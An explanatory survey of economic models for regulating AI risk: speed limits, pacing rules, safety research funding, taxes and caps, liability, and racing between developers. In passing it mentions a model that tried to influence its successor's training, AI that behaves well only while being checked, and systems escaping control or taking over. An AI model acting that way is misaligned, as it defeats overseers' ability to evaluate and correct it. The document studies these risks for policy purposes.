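Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion belongs in the bottom right corner of the table, and Gans's case for speed is strongest in the top left. The dispute is therefore about facts, which may differ from one harm to another. A lab can show whether a drug damages the liver, because livers work in much the same way outside the lab. It is much harder to study in a lab how education changes when every student has a chatbot, since teachers and students will change how they work. Acemoglu and Lensman anticipate this objection and argue that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. That is probably true of some cyberattacks, but less so of harms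 caused by millions of people changing their habits.

A planner can also affect how reversible adoption is. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where early reactor choices reflected military needs more than safety, and the industry then found it hard to change course. He suggests funding several different approaches to AI even if one dominates the market, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. This makes it safer to learn about AI by using it, but the money would be wasted if the dominant approach turned out to be fine.

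### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Regulators usually can't tell which of these cases they are in, because the firms developing the technology learn about its dangers in ways that outsiders can't observe and may have reasons not to share what they learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well despite this uncertainty. In their model, people learn both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time, and nobody can scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

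The recommended policy is a cap on how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the path she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it.

In the two-period example with irreversible adoption and a 30 percent chance of harm, the regulator would set the first cap as follows.

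- If conclusive studies are due before the second period, the cap is zero.
- If only use reveals the harm, the cap is 58 percent of the economy.
- If she will learn nothing either way, the cap is 100 percent.

The cap then rises if she learns reassuring news and stays where it is if the news is bad. It never falls, because in this model no one can undo an advance.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case, taken over what the firm might know and how keen on risk it might be. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case she can't do better than the path she would choose herself. If a firm that knows more stays below the cap, it has either seen bad news or is waiting in case some arrives. Since the firm likes risk more than the regulator does, anything that makes it hold back would have worried her at least as much,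 so its caution can only help her.

A tax on progress would not give the same protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how a tax could fail when harms are rare and extreme. Each stage of development without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, always just enough for it to pay the tax and continue. A regulator with the same belief would have stopped long before. A hard cap stops the firm however confident it has become, but under a tax the expected loss to society has no limit in the worst case.

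Their 2026 paper also shows that, of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through, at least when the technology advances in a finite number of steps. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may try to influence the change.

The guarantee covers the firm's learning but not the regulator's. The regulator still has to know how good her own evidence is and how likely it is to improve, and she will set a bad cap if she is badly informed. The model also assumes that danger depends only on how advanced the technology is. A firm that has fallen behind the cap may catch up in a single leap, which would be a problem if rapid development is itself dangerous.

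Slower progress can also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a harmful technology become harmless at some rate. The speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator now has to know how quickly safety work succeeds.

### When nobody survives to learn

In all of these models, society survives the harm and can respond to it. After a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors that can switch back do so, and the economy continues. They set the starting probability of disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuses. But the damage in their model is a multiple of output, and people survive it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper for general readers, accordingly presents Acemoglu and Lensman's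 case for delay as applying to risks short of extinction.

The risk of extinction weakens the case for adopting a technology gradually. Keeping the technology out of most sectors limits the damage if each sector is harmed separately, but not if a single use could kill everyone. In that case, restricting use helps only if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

Gans's case for speed is weakened more, because it relies on people noticing the harm and stopping. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. That is good advice if a small experiment can only cause a small accident, but it doesn't help with an engineered virus, which has to escape only once to cause a disaster.

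Delaying adoption still has option value if society can learn about the danger without suffering the catastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 100 units without a new technology. If the technology is safe, the future is worth 105 if society adopts it now and 104 if society tests it first. There is a 2 percent chance that the technology would kill everyone, so adopting it now is worth 0.98 × 105 = 102.9. If tests would detect a deadly technology 80 percent of the time, and society would then abandon it, waiting is worth 103.5. If they would detect it only half the time, the two choices are worth about the same.

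Survival alone is weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, as the years since 1949 illustrate. If a technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and a harmful technology causes extinction at a rate of 0.1 percent a year, then 20 years of survival lower that chance only to 19.7 percent.

People can learn much faster from near misses and smaller accidents. Suppose the hazard is still 0.1 percent a year if the technology is dangerous, but only one incident in a hundred ends in extinction. A dangerous technology would then cause an incident about once every ten years, and 20 years without one would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 20 to about 3 percent. If an incident did happen, people would almost certainly survive it and could act on what they had learned. But if half of all incidents ended in extinction, 20 years without one would lower the chance only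 to 19.4 percent.

So the same accident-free record can be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on how often small accidents would happen before a fatal one. Nobody knows how often that would be for a new technology. There have been many warnings about the danger of nuclear weapons, but an AI system able to take control might do so without any earlier warning.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause in large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary harms. For rare and extreme harms, relying on it leads to the kind of growing confidence that their own earlier paper warns about, and a speed limit offers no protection when the regulator shares that confidence.

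## Safety research, and rules set before its productivity is known

A regulator may know exactly how dangerous a technology is without knowing how quickly research can make it safer. In most of the models so far, the planner buys safety year by year, and the protection ends when she stops paying. But much of what protects people is knowledge, such as the recipe for a vaccine or the design of a lock that prevents an unauthorised missile launch. Such knowledge stays useful for years, but it takes time to produce, however much the planner spends. She therefore has to start funding research before the danger arrives, without knowing how much protection it will yield.

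### Workers and scientists

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper began as a draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019. In the draft's model, people do one of four jobs. They make consumption goods, make safety goods such as pollution controls, secure laboratories and arms treaties, or work as scientists looking for better ways to make one or the other. The planner decides how many people do each job. Jones's 2016 model of life-saving research divides people in the same way, but its life-saving goods reduce ordinary deaths rather than the chance that everyone dies at once.

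The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^p × H^(−q)

Here C is the world's total consumption and H is its total output of safety goods. The hazard rises by p percent when C rises by 1 percent, and falls by q percent when H rises by 1 percent. Aschenbrenner writes ε and β for p and q. He uses totals because the chance that a dangerous virus escapes depends on how much dangerous biotechnology exists, not on the amount per person.

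If the economy doubles and society keeps the same share of people in each job, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(p−q). With those shares fixed, the hazard grows without limit as the economy grows if p is larger than q, and falls if p is smaller than q.

The planner can do better by moving people into safety work as society gets richer, but this has a limit. In this model, economic growth comes from population growth, because more people find more ideas. Let n be the population growth rate, and let R be the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when population rises by 1 percent. Suppose almost everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant.

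1. Total consumption grows at the rate n, which raises the hazard at the rate p × n.
2. Safety goods grow at the rate n × (1 + R), because there are more people and each of them produces more. This lowers the hazard at the rate q × n × (1 + R).
3. The hazard therefore falls only if p is less than q × (1 + R).

If p is larger than that, the planner can contain the hazard only by letting each person's consumption fall until life is no longer worth living. The table shows whether civilisation has any chance of lasting.

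| Danger of consumption | Fixed shares | Best policy, γ above 1 | Best policy, γ of 1 or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p below q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p between q and q × (1 + R) | No | Yes | No |
| p above q × (1 + R) | No | No | No |

Policy decides the outcome only in the middle row. Aschenbrenner takes a range of 0.5 to 2 for R from earlier work on growth, so the planner can manage the risk if p is at most 1.5 to 3 times q, depending on R. He thinks the lower end of the range may be more realistic, since other economists have found that new ideas are getting harder to find.

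Aschenbrenner's simulation sets p at 0.4, q at 0.3 and γ at 1.5, with a discount rate of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent a year. Today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, and about 95 percent of workers make consumption goods. As people get richer, the planner first moves workers into safety and only later moves scientists, so for a long time society mostly makes more use of existing safety knowledge. The hazard doesn't peak for centuries, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 19 percent, compared with 65 percent in the later simulation. Doubling population growth for 30 years raises that 19 percent chance by 1.5 percentage points, while a 40-year boom followed by 40 years of zero population growth lowers it by about 0.17 points. Aschenbrenner offers these numbers as an illustration and warns that the predicted path of the hazard is hard to test because it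 takes centuries to turn down.

### Whether catastrophe could really be unavoidable

Aschenbrenner thinks p is probably larger than q. Output and the hazard both seem to have grown manyfold over the past century, even though the safety share has probably risen. If that share didn't fall, his formula implies that p exceeds q. But he found no good data on the share, and the inference assumes that safety technology kept up with other technology. If nearly all scientists worked on consumption goods, a constant share of workers would have produced less and less safety relative to consumption, and the hazard could have risen even with p below q.

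Past values of p and q may also be poor predictors of future ones. Society could stop making the most dangerous goods and keep the rest, which would lower p without making anyone poor. A mature technology might raise q, for example if reliable AI systems became good at detecting new viruses. A planner who measured p and q today could conclude that catastrophe was unavoidable, even if changes like these would make it avoidable within a few decades.

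The bleakest row of the table also depends on endless population growth, which demographers don't expect. Aschenbrenner says that ending population growth would bring only temporary relief, because safety technology would stop improving. His own equations imply something else. A constant number of scientists still adds ideas every year, though each percentage improvement takes longer than the one before. If each person's consumption stays constant and almost everyone works on safety, the hazard eventually falls like

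t^(−qR/λ)

where λ, which is at most 1, measures how much research output rises when more scientists work at the same time. Cumulative risk is then finite if q × R is larger than λ, however large p is. With R at 2 and λ at 1, a q above 0.5 would be enough. With the simulation's q of 0.3, the hazard would fall too slowly and catastrophe would still be certain.

Aschenbrenner suggests concentrating on the only cases where policy can secure permanent survival. That makes sense for someone who cares only about permanent survival. For everyone else, it matters a great deal whether a catastrophe comes in fifty years or five thousand, and a planner who discounts at 2 percent cares mostly about the first few generations.

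The comparison between fixed shares and the best policy is more robust than the exact thresholds, but how much a society gains by raising its safety effort depends on how easily scientists find safety ideas. Aschenbrenner assumes that safety ideas are as easy to find as ideas for consumption goods, because he knows of no reason to think otherwise. For AI, the two kinds of research could differ a lot. Thousands of computers can search for a more capable system at once, while checking whether that system is trustworthy may take patient work that is hard to divide.

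### Proposals to pace AI

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier", or control how fast the most advanced AI improves. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which tentatively proposes four rules that the United States could adopt by itself.

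1. A temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers with existing models.
2. Compute floors, which are minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In their example, at least 70 percent goes to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable.
3. A lag on the AI that companies use to develop more AI. They might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
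4. A risk ceiling. Independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government caps it, for example at 1 percent a month.

The forecasters recommend starting with the simplest rules and working towards the risk ceiling, which they consider best if assessors can do the job well. Under a ceiling, companies get credit for anything that lowers the risk, such as choosing a safer but much less efficient design or withdrawing a model that had tried to influence its successor's training. They would get no credit for these steps under a pause or a compute floor. But assessors would have to estimate the risk of something nobody has experienced, while companies pressed them for a low figure. The AI Futures Project also admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow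 a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Compute floors need less judgment, but a company could label ordinary development as safety research. The proposed remedy is to make companies publish the code and results of whatever they count towards the floor. A company that cheated would then pay for the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. But a company won't use its most valuable secrets in work it has to publish, so the safety research may not fit its best models. The forecasters would therefore start with a floor of about 5 percent and raise it if the published work turned out to be useful.

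Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case for pacing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Gan, Amodei argues that slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two to test AI systems, understand how they work and make them pursue the goals their developers intend. He adds that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Delay is worthwhile only if he is right that researchers could use the time well.

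### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks what a regulator can promise before anyone knows how productive safety research is. He models the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task, two milestones that the AI Futures Project uses. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

The developer divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among three uses. At full speed, half goes to research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The hazard is

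(state hazard + transition hazard) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. Safety research has diminishing returns. If the developer raised its share of compute from 5 to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast.

The regulator promises to keep a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents a rival country that would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

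Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan infers a starting value from an example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, AI has a 75 percent chance of taking over if development proceeds at full speed and about a 40 percent chance under a risk ceiling. Gan treats the ceiling as equivalent to a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research. For such a pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He calls this the fitted productivity. It is a guess, because the forecasters said they were highly uncertain and gave their figures only "for the sake of example".

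With these numbers, Gan works out the least that any policy must achieve.

1. Without safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Development may last 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay.
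4. The work fits into 30 months only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value.

If the regulator can't rule out a productivity of half the fitted value, no rule lets her guarantee both promises. The required productivity depends heavily on what she promises. It would rise to about 0.72 if the permitted delay were 6 months instead of 12. If the ceiling were half as high, one more halving would raise the required productivity to about 0.67.

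Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the developer could spend all 30 months on safety research and still finish the final model.

### Learning first

Gan's solution is for the developer to put all its compute into safety research for 12 months, without building more capable models, before continuing its planned development. Compute quadruples in that year, so an eighth of it can then do what half would have done a year earlier. The developer can therefore follow its original path exactly, one year late, while seven eighths of its compute stays in safety research.

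This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that level, the first year yields about 2.8 halvings and the next 18 months about four more. The total of about 6.8 is one more than in the earlier calculation, which left out the transition hazard. Including it doubles the hazard, because training the final model at full pace is as dangerous as running it.

Gan reports a catastrophe risk of 8 percent under this policy, compared with 75 percent at full speed. However, he calculates the first figure at 0.69 times the fitted productivity of safety research and the second at the fitted value. Solving his equations at the lower productivity gives a risk of about 88 percent at full speed, so the policy lowers the risk from about 88 to 8 percent. At the fitted value, it lowers the risk from 75 to 2 percent.

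This leaves customers without services for 30 months, a loss Gan counts as 13 percent of the value of services over five years. The percentage is small because compute doubles ten times in five years, so most of the value comes near the end. His other versions leave customers with more.

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Risk at the fitted productivity | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
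| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

The version with 7.5 months of learning is the cheapest that meets both promises at the fitted productivity, but it has no margin for error because the hazard reaches the ceiling just as development ends. The last version costs slightly more over five years and still lets the hazard exceed the ceiling at that productivity, because it puts only 5 percent of compute into safety while the models are becoming most dangerous.

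### Why a ceiling may not make anyone start early

A monthly ceiling on hazard doesn't by itself make a company do safety research early. In Gan's scenario, the earliest model's hazard is only about 0.2 percent a month, far below the ceiling, and a company at full speed doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13. A company that considers only the current month's limit can therefore carry on as usual for a year and then find that it lacks the safety knowledge to continue.

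Gan simulates a rule under which a company slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, along with versions of the other pacing proposals. He adjusts each rule to delay development by 12 months. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under three assumptions about safety research. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in all three cases.

| Rule | A quarter of the fitted productivity | Fitted productivity | Productivity triples as AI improves |
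| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 69% | 63% | 62% |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 54% | 20% | 20% |
| Compute floors | 60% | 16% | 12% |
| Lag on the AI used in research | 87% | 68% | 56% |
| Slowing down only at the risk ceiling | 99.5% | 65% | 10% |

At the fitted productivity, compute floors do far better than a ceiling that companies wait to reach. The floors slow development from the start, when delay is fairly safe, and they produce knowledge that protects every later model. The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, saying that fixed compute shares add most of their time when capability is low, whereas time is worth more later, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI can help with safety research.

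The last column partly supports the AI Futures Project. If safety research triples in productivity as AI improves, slowing down late leaves a risk of 10 percent, slightly less than the floors do. If research stays unproductive, the same approach is disastrous, because the company spends most of the extra year with its most dangerous models and learns little from it. The ceiling could be the best or the worst rule in the table, depending on how productive safety research becomes, which nobody knows. A company that foresaw the ceiling and prepared for it would do much better than this one, as the policy of learning first shows.

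Gan also compares start times for a single 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes to safety. If the productivity of safety research is constant, the developer should pause immediately, which lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if productivity triples. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as AI advances. The best start is then month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If the current model is already dangerous to run, a late pause means living with that danger for a year. The case for waiting would be stronger if most of the danger came from training new models.

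Compute floors and pauses also fix the dates regardless of what safety research achieves. A ceiling limits the hazard but lets the dates slip. The choice is similar to that between a pollution tax, which leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, and a cap, which leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the company that slows down only at the limit would finish development up to 25 months late at half the fitted productivity and 52 months late at a quarter of it. Few governments would keep the ceiling that long if they believed a rival would overtake them after 12 months.

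If safety research produced nothing, most ways of slowing down would do harm by adding months with dangerous models. Compute floors would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, and a lag would raise it by about 17. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by nearly 5 points, because compute would build up during the pause and let the developer pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that the transition hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous (ζ above 1), catching up could cancel the gain.

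### How much the numbers can bear

Gan says his magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. Other people's judgments about AI would change the required productivity. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, the higher of the survey medians that Jones cites, and the ceiling stayed at 1.6 percent a month per company, the final model's hazard would be about 4.4 times the ceiling. Halving the hazard twice would nearly bring it down to the ceiling, and the required productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether a given ceiling is demanding. Gan instead lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, which leaves the required productivity at 0.57.

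The policy of learning first also depends on old knowledge helping to keep new models safe. If half of that knowledge became obsolete over the period, the policy would need a research productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69 and would fail even at the fitted value. Such a loss could easily happen, because methods for checking an AI that writes software may be of little use on one that can recognise the check and behave well until it is over.

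If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, learning first would work at a slightly lower productivity, 0.59. But customers would lose 43 percent of five years' services, because they would get nothing until month 48.

Gan assumes that the developer obeys the rules, that the rival doesn't react to them and that the danger ends when AI reaches the second milestone. The last assumption, which he takes from the AI Futures Project's example, is especially optimistic. It might hold because an AI still under control at that point could help make its successors safe. If it couldn't, society would still face its most dangerous technology, and a planner would have to count all the later years too.

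A ceiling on monthly risk also allows a high total risk. If three companies each ran a risk of 1.6 percent a month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than Gan's figure for full speed without any rules. Learning first results in a much lower total risk because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator could instead set a budget for cumulative risk, but Gan points out that this would face the same problem of fitting enough safety research in before the deadline.

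Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would be valuable even if the research itself became no more productive. To keep both promises, a regulator who could rule out only productivities below 0.69 would have to ask customers to give up 13 percent of five years' services. If new evidence let her rule out all productivities below the fitted value, she could keep the same promises by asking customers to give up 4.1 percent.

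## Why firms and governments spend less than the planner would

Firms and governments decide how much to spend on safety, and they count only part of the danger that the planner counts. A company whose AI system might end civilisation stands to lose its future profits and its owners' lives, a tiny share of the total loss. A government cares mostly about its own citizens. Economists call the harm a decision does to other people an externality. Protection against extinction is also a global public good, because a country that pays for it protects every other country and can't exclude those that paid nothing. So each country has a reason to spend little and rely on the others.

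### How the safety share shrinks

Suppose the world consists of N equal countries. Each causes 1/N of the hazard and cares only about its own people. If a country gives up 1 percent of its consumption, its own part of the hazard falls by β percent, so the world's hazard falls by only β/N percent. The condition that guides Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v, becomes

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v/N

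If every country reasons this way, each consumes N^(1/(β+γ−1)) times the fraction of possible consumption that the planner would choose, up to the point where it spends nothing on safety. In their simulation, the exponent is 0.4. The table applies this to the world 125 years from now, when the planner would give up 71 percent of possible consumption for safety.

| Independent countries | Safety share | Hazard per year |
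| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the planner) | 71% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 62% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.70% |
| 20 | 4% | 1.2% |
| 25 or more | 0 | 1.3% |

Ten countries would also start spending on safety about 75 years later than the planner, and the hazard would more than quadruple in the meantime. The chance of surviving forever from today would fall from 65 percent to just under 50 percent with two countries and to 12 percent at most with ten. These figures are based on a fixed value of the future, v. But a more dangerous future is worth less, so the countries would spend even less.

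National selfishness is much less of an obstacle to cheap measures. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, their $400 billion package is worth $646 billion to Americans, so a country with half as much at stake wouldn't pay for it alone. On their preferred assumptions, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost, so a country with a twentieth of America's stake would still pay for it. If those assumptions are right, the US government is neglecting its own citizens by not buying the package, which national selfishness can't explain.

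A company bears a far smaller share of the harm than a country does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model one AI developer and N households. Each new user brings some benefit but does a small amount of harm to every household. The planner counts the harm to all N households plus any harm to the developer. The developer counts only the harm to itself, which is either zero or the same as one household's. So even if the developer is harmed as much as a household, it counts only 1/(N + 1) of the harm that the planner counts.

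### Taxes and liability

The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the company for the harm it does to others. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing an AI system, and the regulator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the system will do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the company shouldn't release the system. A $50 billion tax, payable before release, would stop the company from releasing it.

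The regulator could instead make the company liable for whatever damage occurs. If the company agrees that the chance is 1 percent, it expects to pay $50 billion and does not go ahead. But if it thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, it expects to pay $5 billion, so it goes ahead. A company with $200 billion in assets would go ahead even if it agreed that the chance is 1 percent. It can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $2 billion. If the damage were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the expected payment would be zero.

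Insurance often covers damage that a company could not pay for with its own assets, and the insurer can demand precautions and charge more for dangerous conduct. But Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that liability leads to the best outcome if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the danger, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. A tax set in advance doesn't depend on the developer's forecast of its own liability, but an optimistic developer will still expose too many people during testing. In the model, the developer first decides how many people should test the system, and an optimist values testing more than the regulator does because it expects the test to go well. For example, if the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number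 of testers, a developer that rates the benefit of testing, relative to its cost, twice as highly as the regulator does will expose four times as many people.

The tax can correct for this only if the regulator knows how optimistic the developer is. Optimists have to pay more, so every developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

### Prices and quantities

A regulator who can't set the right tax on danger can cap it instead. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in 1974, for a regulator who doesn't know firms' compliance costs. If safety turns out to be more expensive than she expected, firms should cut back on it a little. They cut back too much under a tax and not at all under a cap.

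If marginal costs and benefits follow straight lines, the two errors have a simple ratio:

error under a tax / error under a cap = slope of marginal benefit / slope of marginal cost

The waste grows with the square of the error, so if the marginal benefit of safety changes twice as steeply as its marginal cost, a tax wastes four times as much as a cap. Guerreiro and colleagues explain the result in terms of costs, saying that a cap is better when marginal costs are fairly flat, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large change in what firms do.

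For existential risk, this comparison seems to favour a tax, provided that somebody can measure the hazard. The planner's expected loss is the hazard times the value of the future, so each extra 0.1 percentage points of hazard does the same harm, and the marginal benefit of removing it is flat. In his paper on ceilings and deadlines, Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each pacing rule. To enforce a risk ceiling, the regulator would have to observe the hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it, and a tax on risk would need the same judgment. To enforce a pause, the regulator would have to observe whether any compute is being used to train or improve models.

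If the danger rises very steeply with the compute a company uses for training, Weitzman's comparison favours a cap on compute. A cap also binds a company that is optimistic about the risk or nearly bankrupt. The case for caps on AI rests largely on regulators being able to count chips more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Testing with liability, or with approval

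In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough to produce the best outcome. But when tests are cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close, even if the developer's liability is limited. Testing can reveal a harm while it is still small enough for the developer to pay for, and liability gives the developer a reason to act on the result.

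The 2026 version gives more weight to disagreement about the risks and recommends a different policy. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of people. After a test, she uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or have the system withdrawn. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, because the developer no longer makes the decisions that depended on its beliefs.

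They point out that financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on a few customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. They also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which the company designed to learn about the risks before a wider release.

The proof defines welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who is wrong about the danger will achieve exactly the outcome her mistaken beliefs favor. It also assumes that the harm from a test is proportional to the number of testers and that the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. These assumptions fit a chatbot that misleads its users, but not a system that could escape human control during the test.

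### Why rivals cut corners

The developer considered so far has no competitors. When companies race, each has a further reason to neglect safety, because a cautious company may lose to a rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, each able to finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Two teams that know each other's capability are enough to illustrate the model. A team's caution, c, is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. The team with the higher capability minus caution wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so e measures the enmity between them.

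Suppose the leader's capability is higher by an amount Δ.

1. If the leader chooses caution c, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than c − Δ, which is worth about c − Δ to it.
2. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × c.
3. The rival therefore gives way only if c is at most Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its caution no higher than 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls to 60 percent, and if enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely careful. Sharing the benefits of AI would make the race safer by making defeat less painful.

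In the full model, adding teams can increase the danger too, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that the danger rises when teams know more about each other, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to take more risks to stay in front.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

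When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though winning has come to have a negative expected value. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. A safe victory is worth 1 unit to a firm, and a disaster is worth −2. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. If a rival wins, the firm gets no prize and still faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected value is −0.8. The firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but it would rather win than have a rival win.

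Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, better-funded firms may spend more on safety as well as speed when they have few competitors, but extra resources make a disaster more likely when there are many. A limit on compute could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by making private firms more careful.

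### How much one company's restraint achieves

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that this response can be weak. He uses the same 18-month period of AI development as his work on ceilings, but with three competing companies. Each decides whether to accept another month of delay, which would lower the cumulative risk to everyone.

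Under a common rule for all three companies, a month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A company acting alone controls a third of the hazard, which triples this threshold to 0.75 points. It also falls behind its rivals in competing for customers, which adds 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The table shows the two effects separately.

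| Situation | Compute for making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it causes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each counts a third of it, but speed wins no customers | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company adopts the common rule's pace, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. When the prize for winning is small compared with the rest of a company's value, rivals respond to one company's slight restraint by speeding up.

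Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put exactly half of their compute into research. His model therefore doesn't test whether competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for less than half of the extra danger on average. The common rule also nearly halts AI development. If it could delay AI by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

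He also finds that companies would slow to the pace set by the common rule if they published every capability discovery immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the whole industry. But a company that published a few months late would keep its lead for those months, and foreign rivals could also read the results.

### When rivals can't tell whether the others have stopped

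At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model of why stopping together is difficult.

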